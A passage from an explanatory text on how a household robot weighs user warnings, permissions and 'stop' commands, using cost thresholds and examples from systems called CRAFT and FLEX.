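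p > cost of accepting a false claim / (cost of accepting a false claim + cost of rejecting a true claim)

| Remark | Cost of accepting it if false | Cost of rejecting it if true | Accept if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The stove is off" | 100 | 1 | 99% |
| "The stove is on" | 1 | 100 | 1% |

The robot should therefore act on a warning even if it is probably mistaken, and refuse a permission even if it is probably correct. If the robot is 95% sure that the stove is off, accepting the permission has an expected loss of 5, while refusing it has an expected loss of 0.95. Inspecting the stove is better than either, with a loss of 0.10.

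When a user gives a warning, the robot should comply first and inspect afterwards. The formula doesn't show this, because it has no separate term for what may happen while the robot is checking. At p = 0.5, a robot following the formula would check the burner before deciding whether to hold back the bowl. That is fine only if the robot keeps hold of the bowl and stops lowering it while it checks.

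"Stop" is a command rather than a claim, so there is nothing to verify. In CRAFT's design, the controller can stop the robot without the planner or the network, and the system doesn't treat an acknowledged command as proof that the robot has stopped. The researchers scheduled an interruption in four of the simulated pushing jobs. The robot stopped each time, and the learning method received no verdict on the action. A household robot could also obey every "stop" immediately without turning it into a rule. A mistaken "stop" would then delay the robot by a few seconds instead of leaving a permanent limit.

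Even so, stopping the robot or adding a limit is not always safe. A robot told to stop while holding a pan over a flame may need to move the pan aside first, because freezing there would make things worse. In the earlier example, an added limit sent the coffee past the child. Several limits together can also make a task impossible.

Many remarks are both a warning and a permission. "Keep the cup lower" protects against a fall but brings the coffee closer to the keyboard. "The stove is off" is worded as information but works as a permission. The robot should therefore check whether a remark, however it is worded, would allow anything that was forbidden before. For keep-out regions, software can check this directly by comparing the old region with the new one. The check is much harder for a list of written rules, and harder still for a policy retrained on the correction.

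In FLEX, Lee and colleagues' system, a correction meant only as a warning, such as "Don't spill on my laptop", can trigger a MASK step that removes other protection. A more careful version could add and widen features immediately but ask the user before removing any. It would have to ask fairly often, because irrelevant features could otherwise build up and make the robot's behaviour worse.
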